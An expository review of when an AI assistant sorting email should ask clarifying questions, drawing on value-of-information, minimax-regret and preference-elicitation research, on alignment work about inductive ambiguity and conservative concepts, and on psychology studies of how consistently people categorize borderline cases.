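In the search through 1,000 ranked emails, four questions left 62 emails in doubt, and six more found the exact line. Suppose those 62 are all shop newsletters, and misfiling one is a loss of only 0.3 to the user. If the assistant stops after four questions and draws the line in the middle of the doubtful stretch, it misfiles about 16 emails on average. A fifth question halves that number and reduces the loss by about 2.4, slightly more than the loss of 2 from asking it. A sixth would reduce the loss by only 1.2, so the assistant should stop at five and accept about eight misfiled newsletters.

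If one of the 62 emails were a receipt for something under warranty, the assistant could ask about that email directly and leave the rest of the boundary vague. The boundary rarely needs to be exact, because precision is worth asking for only where actual messages fall and mistakes about them would be serious.

### Irreversible actions and repeated use

A wrong deletion has a loss of 30 because the receipt is gone. If the assistant instead moves receipts to a folder that the user checks, the loss from a mistake might be only 3. Moving the receipt then has an expected loss of 0.6, and the assistant should do it without asking. Keeping the receipt also lets the assistant ask about it next week, an advantage that the one-off calculation leaves out.

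The assistant needs to be much surer before skipping the question when an action can't be undone. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which covers robots that take spoken or written instructions, sets the loss from carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20, the loss from an unnecessary question about a clear one at 1, and the loss from asking about an unsafe one at 2. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the worst possibility is that the robot lacks the right tool, which has a loss of 3, a probability of two thirds is enough. In tests on written household instructions, this rule had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. Across all the test sets, it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions.

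A question is more worth asking when its answer can be reused. Suppose wrongly keeping a receipt counts as a loss of 1, and interrupting the user with a question counts as a loss of 2. A question about one receipt is worth only 0.8. But if the user gets two such receipts a month and the answer applies to all of them, the question is worth about 19 over a year. Three receipts are enough to justify asking. This assumes that the user doesn't change their mind and that the first receipt is typical of the others.

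The system also has to remember the answer. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), an agent checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before asking it. With the same cap on the number of questions, this reduced the paper's measure of the burden on simulated users by 13%. At an equal burden, an agent that reviewed its questions without the record did slightly worse than one that didn't review them.

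### Preferences learned from earlier users

To calculate the value of information, the system needs probabilities for what the user wants. Chajewska and colleagues estimate these from earlier users. They tested their method on prenatal diagnosis, where a woman must weigh the risk that a test causes a miscarriage against her wish to know about a chromosomal disorder. They had data on the preferences of 51 pregnant women. They trained the program on four fifths of the women and had it advise the rest, using each woman's recorded preferences to answer its questions.

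The program asks standard gambles, so it has to choose an outcome to ask about and a probability *s* for the gamble. Although *s* can take infinitely many values, only a few need checking. Under any fixed plan of tests and treatment, expected utility is a straight-line function of how much the woman values that outcome, so the best plan changes only where two of these lines cross. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable question is always about one of those crossing points. Her answer shows whether the value she places on the outcome is above or below a point where the program's advice would change.

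With a looser stopping threshold, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, even though the model had 108 possible outcomes. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, its advice fell short of the best possible by 0.01 to 0.04 on average and by 0.28 in the worst case. A stricter threshold required 5.9 to 9 questions and reduced the average shortfall to 0.015 or less.

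The questions were also fairly easy to answer. The first was on average 0.41 from the point where the woman would be indifferent between the two choices, and people answer most reliably when far from that point. By the third question the distance had shrunk to 0.13.

### Planning several questions ahead

Chajewska and colleagues' program values each question as if it were the last. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Craig Boutilier gives an example where this goes wrong. Six outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which pair the user likes. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or one of six gambles, each with an equal chance of leading to either of two neighbouring outcomes.

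Without any answers, the safe option is best. If the system asks about one outcome and the user likes it, two pairs are still possible. A gamble on one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, which averages 0.725, less than the safe option's 0.75. If the user dislikes the outcome, four pairs are possible and the gambles are worth even less. No single answer changes the decision, so each question on its own has a value of zero, and a program that looks one question ahead takes the safe option without asking. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95, minus 0.02 for each question.

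The same thing can happen in a mailbox. If an old receipt is safe to delete only when the warranty has expired and the user has filed their tax return, the answer to one question alone may not justify deleting it.

Boutilier's solution is to include the value of later questions in the value of the first. If *P* is the system's current set of probabilities and *P_r* is what they become after answer *r*, the value of being in state *P* is

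*V*(*P*) = max{ value of the best action now, max_*q* [ −*c*(*q*) + γ Σ_*r* Pr(*r*) *V*(*P_r*) ] }

where *c*(*q*) is the cost of question *q* and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Solving this exactly is impractical because there are infinitely many possible states, so Boutilier approximates *V* in advance. For a problem with only four outcomes, this took over three hours on a computer of 2002, but choosing each question during the interview then took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was rough, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

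### Deciding without probabilities

A new assistant may have no earlier users to learn from. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, therefore make decisions without probabilities. For a given set of preferences *u*, the *regret* of an action is how much worse it is than the best action for someone with those preferences. *Minimax regret* chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

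min_*a* max_*u* [ EU(*a\*_u*, *u*) − EU(*a*, *u*) ]

Here EU is expected utility, *a\*_u* is the best action for preferences *u*, and *u* ranges over all the preferences that fit the answers so far. For the receipt, deleting has a maximum regret of 30 and keeping has a maximum regret of 5, so the assistant should keep it if it can't ask. A certain answer reduces the maximum regret from 5 to 0, which outweighs the burden of asking. If wrongly keeping the receipt had a regret of only 1, the reduction would not outweigh that burden. This method gives the same advice as before but doesn't need the figure of 0.8.

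Ignoring probabilities can also lead to bad advice. Suppose the same losses apply to the shoe shop's sale notice, and there is one chance in a thousand that the user wants to keep it. The expected loss from deleting it is 0.03, but the maximum regret is still 30, so the assistant would ask about this notice and every other one. A designer who wants to use minimax regret on a mailbox first has to rule out the far-fetched possibilities, which requires judging how probable they are.

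Regret leaves out losses that no action could have avoided. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use it to value each missing fact in 43 planning tasks. In one of these, a sweet factory's records have an outdated price for glucose syrup. With the true price, the best possible profit is $2,800 instead of $3,250, but the best recipe is the same, so there is no point in asking about it. The price of maltose does change the recipe, so a question about it has some value. Facts can also gain or lose value in combination. In a task about planning car rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but it matters once the planner knows the other restrictions. (The language models they tested uncovered facts that mattered only slightly more often than similar facts that didn't.)

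Minimax regret also needs a rule for choosing questions. The obvious rule is to pick the question whose worst answer reduces the maximum regret most. In Wang and Boutilier's simulations of bidding at auctions, this rule always got stuck within five questions, because every remaining question had at least one answer that brought no immediate improvement. Choosing the question with the greatest average improvement worked much better. To calculate that average, and only for that, they treated all preferences consistent with the answers so far as equally likely. After five questions, the decisions were within 0.1 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1, but guaranteeing this took up to 20 questions. As with the emails on a circle, many of the questions confirmed a decision that was already good.

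### Value of information in language agents

The older programs worked with a fixed list of outcomes and numerical preferences. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to requests in ordinary language, with a language model supplying the probabilities. At each turn, the method works as follows.

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
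2. It proposes a few questions that are either yes/no or multiple choice.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility.
4. It revises the probabilities as if the user had given each answer in turn, and the program calculates how good the best action would then be.
5. The program subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

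Dong and colleagues tested this method in four domains, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. In the first two, the agent guessed one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, and diagnosed one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the other two, it recommended a flight to someone whose earlier choices it had seen, and shopped online from requests with the details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

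Two examples show how the stakes affect when the value-of-information method stops asking questions. It stopped asking about the animal after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident, because a correct guess was worth little. In the medical case, the model was 90% confident in the wrong diagnosis after nine questions. A confidence threshold would have stopped there, but the value-of-information method continued and reached the correct diagnosis after 13 questions.

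The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest gain, 1.36 points, came from Gemini on the two guessing tasks combined, with a question cost of 0.05. The method scored 5.01, and the best alternative, asking five questions every time, scored 3.65. The combined score counts ten animal games for each diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. However, for the same model and question cost, the paper's appendix lists 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for prompting the model to ask when needed, a gain of only 0.26. The gains were smaller in the other domains. With GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.05, the method scored 0.25 on flights, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative. On shopping it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 for asking nothing.

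The paper describes the 1.36-point gain as one in "high-cost settings", but the method did worse when questions cost even more. At a cost of 0.10 it scored 0.90 below the best alternative, and at 0.20 it scored 0.96 below an agent that asked nothing. An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the result at 0.20 would have been very unlikely if the model's probabilities had been accurate. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

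### Users with unusual tastes

Even with accurate probabilities, a rule that maximizes the average benefit can serve some users badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, show this with a simple model. Each user has *n* yes/no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. In one group all the preferences start as 0, and in the other they all start as 1. Each preference then flips with probability *p*, so people mostly resemble their group but have some tastes of their own. The system asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses *B* of them wrongly, the user's utility is

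*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

A question therefore carries the same penalty as a wrong guess, so asking about one preference is worthwhile only if the answer helps the system guess the others.

Suppose there are ten preferences and the groups are the same size. If *p* is 0.1, asking one question raises the average utility from 5 to about 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group. If *p* is 0.4, the answer is only weak evidence of the user's group, and asking one question lowers the average to about 4.7.

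Now suppose *p* is 0.1 but nine users in ten belong to the same group. The system does best on average by asking nothing and guessing that everyone has the majority's preferences. The average utility is 8.2, but users in the majority get 9 and those in the minority get 1. Asking two questions would raise the minority's utility to about 6, but it would lower the majority's to about 7.1 and the average to 7. An assistant that keeps every receipt because nine users in ten keep theirs makes the same choice, and its mistakes all affect the tenth user.

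Park and colleagues then give extra weight to the users who do worst, using a parameter γ that is zero for the plain average. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four when γ was zero, nine when it was 5, and all ten when it was 10. But more concern for fairness doesn't always mean more questions. In the model, where a question counts as much as a wrong guess, asking about everything leaves every user with a utility of zero. As γ increases, the best number of questions can rise at first, but it eventually falls to none.

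The model doesn't account for users volunteering their preferences, which could help the minority. Someone who knows their tastes are unusual can say so in the first message. But that puts the effort on the people the guesses already serve worst, and Park and colleagues point out that some users, such as a traveller planning a trip to an unfamiliar city, don't know which group they belong to.

### Estimating the cost of a question

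All of these methods need a question cost, or a stopping threshold that stands in for one, and the advice can depend heavily on the value chosen. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person first. If a question costs 1, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less than 82% of the time. The threshold falls to 59% at a cost of 3 and 24% at a cost of 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask. Derner's results are also sensitive to the cost. If asking cost three times as much, a robot deciding whether an instruction is clear or unsafe should never ask. It should carry out the instruction if it is more than 83% likely to be clear, and otherwise refuse.

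Most methods assign the same penalty to every question. Dong and colleagues do this and describe it as a simplification. Chajewska and colleagues suggest a larger penalty for questions near the point of indifference, which are harder to answer, and a smaller one for a second question in a row about the same outcome. For a category, this would give the largest penalty to questions about borderline cases, whose answers are also the least reliable.

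Users also seem to mind some questions more than others. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation with less useful questions more tiring, and question length made little difference. If this also holds for the people who have to answer, useless questions should carry a larger penalty in addition to having less value, so a fixed penalty of 2 per question would be too low for them.

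An error in estimating a question's burden on the user does limited damage to a single decision. Suppose the assistant estimates the burden of a question about the receipt at 2, but the user is busy and the true burden is 5. The answer is worth 4, so asking leaves the user worse off by 1. The loss can never exceed the error in the estimate, here 3, and there is no loss if the true burden is below 4. Over many questions, though, these losses add up.

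Dong and colleagues' appendix gives some idea of how much it matters in practice when an agent assumes the wrong penalty for asking a question. On the guessing tasks with GPT-4.1, an agent that assumed a penalty of 0.01 when it was really 0.05 scored 9.10, about the same as the 9.07 scored by an agent that assumed the right penalty. The opposite mistake was more serious with Gemini. An agent that assumed 0.05 when the penalty was really 0.01 asked too little and scored 6.01 instead of 7.38.

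Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule based on Dong and colleagues' method, but it didn't reduce the burden on simulated users. A fixed cap on the number of questions did, though it lowered task success somewhat. This is weak evidence against value of information, because their rule compared a question's *information gain* with a threshold and so could not distinguish the two receipts at the start of this section.

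A designer can work out how large a question's burden must be to change the decision, instead of choosing a single figure for that burden. For the receipt, the decision changes at 4, so the assistant should ask if the true burden is anywhere between 1 and 3. Zhang and colleagues do the same for whole conversations, because they don't know how much each user values their own attention. In their customer-service tests, a cap of three questions and no cap were equally good for users who would give up about two points of task success, out of 100, to avoid one unit of burden, where a clear and useful question counts as one unit. Users who would give up more were better off with the cap.

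## The argument that questions about edge cases can settle the wrong concept

An assistant can calculate a question's value only for the concepts it is considering. If these are all versions of the same wrong idea, every question may seem worthwhile and the user may answer each one correctly, yet the assistant still ends up with the wrong category. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, makes this argument using an old story about tanks.

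### The tank fable

In the story, researchers train a neural network to detect tanks hidden in a forest. It does very well, but then someone notices that the photographers took all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the empty ones on cloudy days. The network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the tank story probably never happened, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version that already calls it a legend. The details vary even at MIRI. Yudkowsky puts the tanks in sunshine, while Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, puts them under cloud. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, have Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. They also repeat a similar story that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about his own laboratory,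 where staff made microscope slides of different bugs on different days and a classifier learned to identify the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, imagines the tank system being able to ask questions. It has learned "bright picture", and to find how bright a picture must be to count, it shows the user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the system is testing, answers that there are no tanks in them. The system infers that only very bright pictures count. Its boundary is now more precise but still unrelated to tanks.

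The failure depends on which images the system picks. If it had shown the user a random pattern as bright as the tank photographs, the user would again have said "no tank", which would have contradicted the brightness rule. But that image would not help the system find a cut-off, because the brightness rule already classifies it.

### The same failure in a mailbox

Suppose the user has deleted a shoe shop's sale notice and kept a letter from their sister, and the assistant takes "promotional" to mean "from a company". The doubtful cases are then messages from senders who are only partly businesses, so the assistant asks about a neighbour's invitation to a pottery sale, a self-employed plumber's offer of a cheap boiler service, and a residents' association's note about bin collections. The user deletes the first two and keeps the third.

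The user means mail whose main purpose is to win customers or supporters, and all three answers fit that meaning. They also fit the rule that a company is anyone who sells things, however small the business. The assistant adopts that rule and deletes a boarding pass, a fraud alert from the bank and the receipt for the headphones. A question about the boarding pass would have exposed the mistake, but the assistant didn't ask one because an airline is obviously a company, so the boarding pass didn't look like an edge case.

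### Finding an edge and noticing a rival

To state the difference exactly, suppose each idea of "promotional" gives every email *x* a score. Let *s*₁(*x*) be how much the sender resembles a company, and *s*₂(*x*) how strongly the email tries to win customers or supporters. For idea *i* and cut-off *t*, the concept is

*x* is promotional if *sᵢ*(*x*) > *t*

Locating an edge means holding the idea *i* fixed and asking questions to find the cut-off *t*. Noticing an inductive ambiguity means seeing that at least two ideas each have a cut-off that fits everything the user has said. The questions about the neighbour, the plumber and the residents' association narrowed down *t* for the first idea but didn't rule out either idea. Only an email that belongs in the category under one idea but not the other, such as the boarding pass, can show which idea the user has in mind.

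Yudkowsky says only that this is "not obviously the same problem" as learning a boundary from few questions. A learner with both ideas in its hypothesis space can handle the two problems together. Suppose the assistant gives the sender idea a probability of 98%, spread evenly over 16 cut-offs, and the purpose idea 2%, with one cut-off. Generalized binary search starts with questions about senders, because these split the probability almost in half. After four answers, one sender cut-off remains, with a sixteenth of the 98%, or about 6%. If the purpose idea fits all four answers, it keeps its 2%, which is now about a quarter of the remaining probability, and the next question is about the boarding pass.

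However, an assistant that stops as soon as it has found the cut-off never asks about the boarding pass. It would ask sooner if it chose questions by their value of information. If the mailbox holds fifty company emails that the user wants, and deleting each one is a loss of 30, then even a 2% chance that the purpose idea is right makes the expected loss from deleting them all 30. Asking about the boarding pass is a loss of only 2.

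### Ways to notice a second concept

In Yudkowsky's account, a person who looked at the photographs would think of tanks, weather and brightness, and could ask in words which the user meant. One question is enough if the user understands the options. The person could also produce new pictures that the candidate concepts would classify differently. Taylor and colleagues suggest making or finding a picture of an American tank in sunshine. Once the user labels it American, brightness can't be the rule. In the mailbox example, the boarding pass also distinguishes between the candidates, as does a campaign letter from a political party, which isn't a company but wants supporters.

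Both methods require the system to have generated a rival concept. Yudkowsky lists possible ways to do this, but he does not present them as tested.

One way to avoid settling the wrong concept is to set the first concept aside and learn again. The assistant could ignore the senders and train only on the text of the emails. If it finds another rule that sorts the examples equally well, it can ask the user which rule they mean. It is hard to keep the old concept out, though, because the text can also reveal the sender, for example through the company's address at the bottom of the email.

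The system can also look for things that the known positives share but the learned concept leaves out. It generates random examples of its concept and checks whether it can tell them apart from the real positives. If the concept is "from a company", the random examples would include invoices and password resets, while the emails the user deleted all contain offers, so the system could easily tell the two sets apart. For the same reason, the system could prefer a concept that predicts the examples more precisely. "Sale notice from a shop" narrows down what the deleted emails look like much more than "from a company" does.

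Yudkowsky's list ends with "Something something Gricean implication", a reference to the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words. The idea is presumably that someone who wanted bright pictures wouldn't have bothered to photograph tanks.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same research programme, describes a more formal method called "knows what it knows" learning. The learner keeps every model that has done well so far and uses them to estimate the probability that a person would say "yes" to each new case. It answers only when the models agree to within ε. Otherwise, it declares the case ambiguous and asks for a label. Its estimates must not be wrong by more than ε, and it must not ask for labels too often. With a small finite set of models, or a linear model with few features, it can meet both requirements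 with high probability.

This guarantee holds only if one of the models is correct. Taylor and colleagues note that in a variant without that requirement, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear models.

A system can also identify too many ambiguities. Soares imagines one that is learning which outcomes are good from examples of happy people. It asks about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second. By the time it asks whether the people need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. An email assistant could similarly waste questions on fonts and days of the week.

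Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, offers a way to choose among the ambiguities in his work on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features behind it no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes images of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the system is given an image of an unsmiling person with the word "happy" on it, it should produce several candidates for what the original examples were about.

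To show where the candidate concepts come from, Armstrong uses images of two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit is also a feature that would sort the images correctly, so there are hundreds of possible concepts. Unlabeled images show which of these matter. If many contain a zero above a one, the system should ask whether the top or bottom digit counts. If many instead contain digits whose halves don't match, it should ask about the halves.

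An assistant can check the mailbox in the same way, without asking the user. Boarding passes and bank alerts show that sender and purpose can vary independently, so it is worth asking the user about the difference. If fonts never vary independently of the sender, the assistant doesn't need to ask about them.

Armstrong allows that extrapolation can have more than one right answer. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but "temperature" can be extended into at least two concepts, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. In cases like that, the system can list the candidates, and someone then has to choose one.

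### Acting only close to known examples

An assistant that can't tell which concept the user meant can instead act only on cases very similar to known examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky and others discussed AI alignment, describes a boundary that is simple but lets in as few cases as possible. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also lets in −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and much narrower, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it isn't simple and can never let in a new case.

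Drawing a category's boundary tightly around known examples is meant to guard against dangers nobody has thought of. In the article's example, a system sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. A rule that only separates the two groups won't exclude poison unless one of the other objects was poisonous. Even then, an example with botulinum toxin may not teach the system to avoid ricin. But the five real burritos contain no poison, so a boundary drawn tightly around them should exclude all poisons without anyone having to list them. Similarly, an assistant that deletes only shop emails with a discount and a deadline won't delete a boarding pass, even if nobody mentioned boarding passes.

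A commenter on the article suggests that this is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly including something. But the penalty applies only to mistakes on labeled examples. If those examples include no wanted email from a company, the rule "delete everything from companies" incurs no penalty.

MIRI's talk describes the drawback of conservatism as rejecting some good sandwiches so as never to accept a toxic one. Suppose the user wants to delete 70 sale notices, 30 charity appeals and 20 campaign letters, but the conservative assistant deletes only the sale notices. If each unwanted email left behind counts as a loss of 1, the total loss is 50. Asking two questions, one about charities and one about campaigns, would reduce the loss to 4. Conservatism is therefore most attractive when the user isn't available or a mistake would be very serious.

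Taylor and colleagues suggest that the conservative concept could include only the cases that are unambiguously positive. With the five readings of "promotional" from earlier, the assistant would delete only what all five would delete. But if "from a company" is the only reading the assistant considers, the boarding pass counts as unambiguously promotional. The Arbital article also suggests showing the user any step that falls outside the conservative boundary, so the assistant would still need to ask questions. It warns that a powerful system searching for the best way to reach a goal might still find dangerous cases inside the boundary.

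### Whether a capable system can work out the answer

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts that noticing ambiguity is the hard part. In a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital article, he argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say if shown two ways of classifying a new image, and so could work out that the person cares about tanks. The remaining problem would be to make the system act on that prediction. Soares similarly suggests that a system with a good model of people may already have enough information to conclude that they care more about brains than about breezes.

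An unsigned reply on Arbital objects that a system can't rely on this knowledge while it is still learning what a "user" is and what a user wants. Another comment agrees, but adds that easier inferences can guide harder ones later, if the designers think carefully about how much to trust the early ones.

This objection is weaker for an assistant built on a language model, which has learned a lot about users and advertising before it reads the user's email. It is unlikely to take "promotional" to mean "from a company". But it can't work out from what people usually mean whether this user counts charity appeals as promotional, because people disagree about them.

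Christiano (2016) also argues that conservative boundaries may not need separate work. If a judge can reliably tell whether something is a burrito, then a system that the judge rewards and that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will make only definite burritos. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system couldn't tamper with and that could detect poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might only need to be modestly more powerful than the system. If it checked 1% of the results, it could use 50 times the system's resources. He still said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge succeed.

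Christiano's argument is stronger in the mailbox case, because the user is the judge and can easily recognize a boarding pass they wanted. This assumes the user sees what the assistant deleted.

### Extending a category without new answers

A conservative assistant that is always right when it says "delete" might seem able to use its own decisions as new examples and extend the category without asking anyone. This possibility came up in response to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting a model to reveal what it knows when camera images may be misleading. The argument, known as the ontology-identification argument, goes as follows.

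1. People label a set of easy cases without error.
2. From these, a method learns a rule that never wrongly says "yes" and correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside the set.
3. The method adds the new case to the set, which is still free of errors.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3.

If step 2 always succeeds, the process can end only when no cases are left. A few easy answers would then settle every case, including ones the person has never considered. But people often extend a concept according to their goals. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. Their earlier decisions didn't settle where this pilot belonged, so they had to choose. The argument's conclusion is that no method can guarantee that step 2 will always succeed, though this isn't a formal proof.

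Critics have offered a simpler argument for the same conclusion. Labels that a system gives itself add no information to the original answers, so if two concepts agree on every easy case and disagree on a new one, retraining on those labels can't show which the person meant. Errors also accumulate. If a rule is 99% reliable and its errors are independent, the chance of making none in 100 extensions is about 37%. The extensions may also be trivial. A system could learn that an essay with a space at the end has the same topic as the essay without it, then do the same for two spaces and for three, and never reach a difficult case.

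The right limit can depend on what people value, though others think the process could stop at a natural limit, with everything inside it safe. An atom-for-atom mirror image of a diamond is as good as the original, but a mirror-image dog would seem healthy and then starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. An assistant can probably extend "delete" from shoe sales to handbag sales by itself, but for charity appeals it needs an answer from the user.

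### Early evidence from pretrained models

The tank fable does not show whether real systems pick questions that separate rival concepts. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, using image and text models already trained on large general datasets. They fine-tuned each model on a few labeled examples, had it request labels for the cases where it was least confident, and repeated the process. For comparison, they gave models labels for randomly chosen cases.

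One dataset that closely resembles the fable contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a model could learn "water in the background" instead of "waterbird". In the test pictures, half the backgrounds don't match. In another dataset, the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a person. Most of the training photographs with people also contain a building, and most of those without people contain a tree.

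| Task | Gain in accuracy over random labels | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times |
| Animals in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| People near trees or buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The pretrained models disproportionately selected pictures of birds on the wrong background for labeling, and accuracy on those pictures rose by 25 points. These models represented both the bird and the background, so a conflict between the two lowered their confidence. A model that had learned only backgrounds would have classified a waterbird on land with high confidence and would not have selected the picture. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate bird types and backgrounds far more easily in the pretrained models' internal representations.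 Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and some did worse. On the wildlife photographs, one model pretrained on a smaller collection also did no better than it did with labels for randomly chosen pictures.

Other results from that period are mixed. In *Plex* (2022), pretrained models that chose their own examples needed 20% to 30% fewer labels to match the best accuracy achieved with randomly chosen examples. But in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), adding a pretrained model to an older selection method usually made its choices worse. That experiment used the pretrained model only to choose the examples, then trained a different model on them from scratch. The most useful examples for the first model may not have been the most useful for the second.

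The labels in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments came from the datasets, so the results don't show how users would cope with the questions. The models could also choose from a pool in which about one bird in twenty was on the wrong background. The tank fable has no equivalent photograph, so a system that can only choose from existing photographs could never ask about a tank on a cloudy day. It would have to create that picture, much as a language model can write an email that the mailbox doesn't contain.

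## Studies of how consistently people classify borderline cases

Most of the methods above assume that the user has a line and that it can be found by asking good questions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people whether items belong to ordinary categories such as fruit and furniture, then repeating the questions days or weeks later.

### Asking the same people twice

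In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students at Princeton 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether each item belonged to its category. About a month later, the students did the whole task again. They agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On intermediate items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often contradicted themselves.

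Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's pairs. For 324 of them, between 5% and 95% of answers were "yes". Of the rest, 120 were almost unanimously judged to be in the category and 38 almost unanimously out. McCloskey and Glucksberg included doubtful items on purpose, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how much of a mailbox is borderline. Individuals changed their minds most often on the items that divided the group.

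In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) asked 32 students about 132 items, roughly two thirds of them borderline, and repeated the task after two weeks. The students gave the same answer both times in 83% of cases.

One item was whether chess is a sport, and 58% of answers were "no". 83% of the students gave the same answer both times, compared with the 51% expected if every student had answered at random with those odds. Most of the students had a settled view about chess but disagreed with each other, so a single question would usually have revealed what a student thought.

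If a person has a fixed view and each answer has the same independent chance of departing from it, a repeat rate of 83% means that about 9% of answers are wrong. This error rate nearly doubles the number of questions needed, according to the earlier calculation for noisy binary search. But 9% is an average over easy and hard items, so the rate must be higher for the hard ones.

An assistant may be able to tell which of a user's answers are likely to change. Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, asked 33 students to categorize 100 items seven times, over two sessions a week apart. The students repeated their first answer 89% of the time. First answers that they later repeated at least three times had an average confidence rating of 86 out of 100 and took an average of 4.1 seconds. For first answers repeated less often, the averages were 62 and 6.1 seconds.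 Asking for a confidence rating adds to the user's burden, but an assistant can time answers without asking anything more of the user. Neither confidence nor speed is a strong signal, as their correlations with how often the answer recurred were 0.37 and 0.25.

### How many versions of a concept people hold

The chess case suggests that people can hold different but stable versions of the same concept. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count these versions. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one an animal or an American politician to think about. Participants then answered 36 comparison questions, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", twice each in the same sitting.

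People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. In the paper, average agreement between two different people is 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. If a share *p* of people choose the first of two options, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 50%. The 33% therefore can't be a plain rate of agreement, and it isn't clear that the 50% can be compared with the 88%.

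To count the versions, Marti and colleagues ran a separate analysis, using a statistical model to group participants who gave similar answers. The model adds a group only if it explains the answers much better. It also allows for people contradicting themselves 12% of the time, so that a few slips don't count as a new version. With about a hundred people per word, the analysis found 5 to 13 versions of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. Marti and colleagues then applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed. They concluded overall that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version for the animals and a 13% to 33% chance for the politicians.

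A second experiment, with 1,000 people and yes/no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced similar counts.

These numbers don't carry over directly to sorting emails, because two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which animals are birds. The number of versions also depends on how much inconsistency the model allows for, which Marti and colleagues measured within one sitting. If people had answered the second time weeks later, they would probably have contradicted themselves more often, and that number might have been lower.

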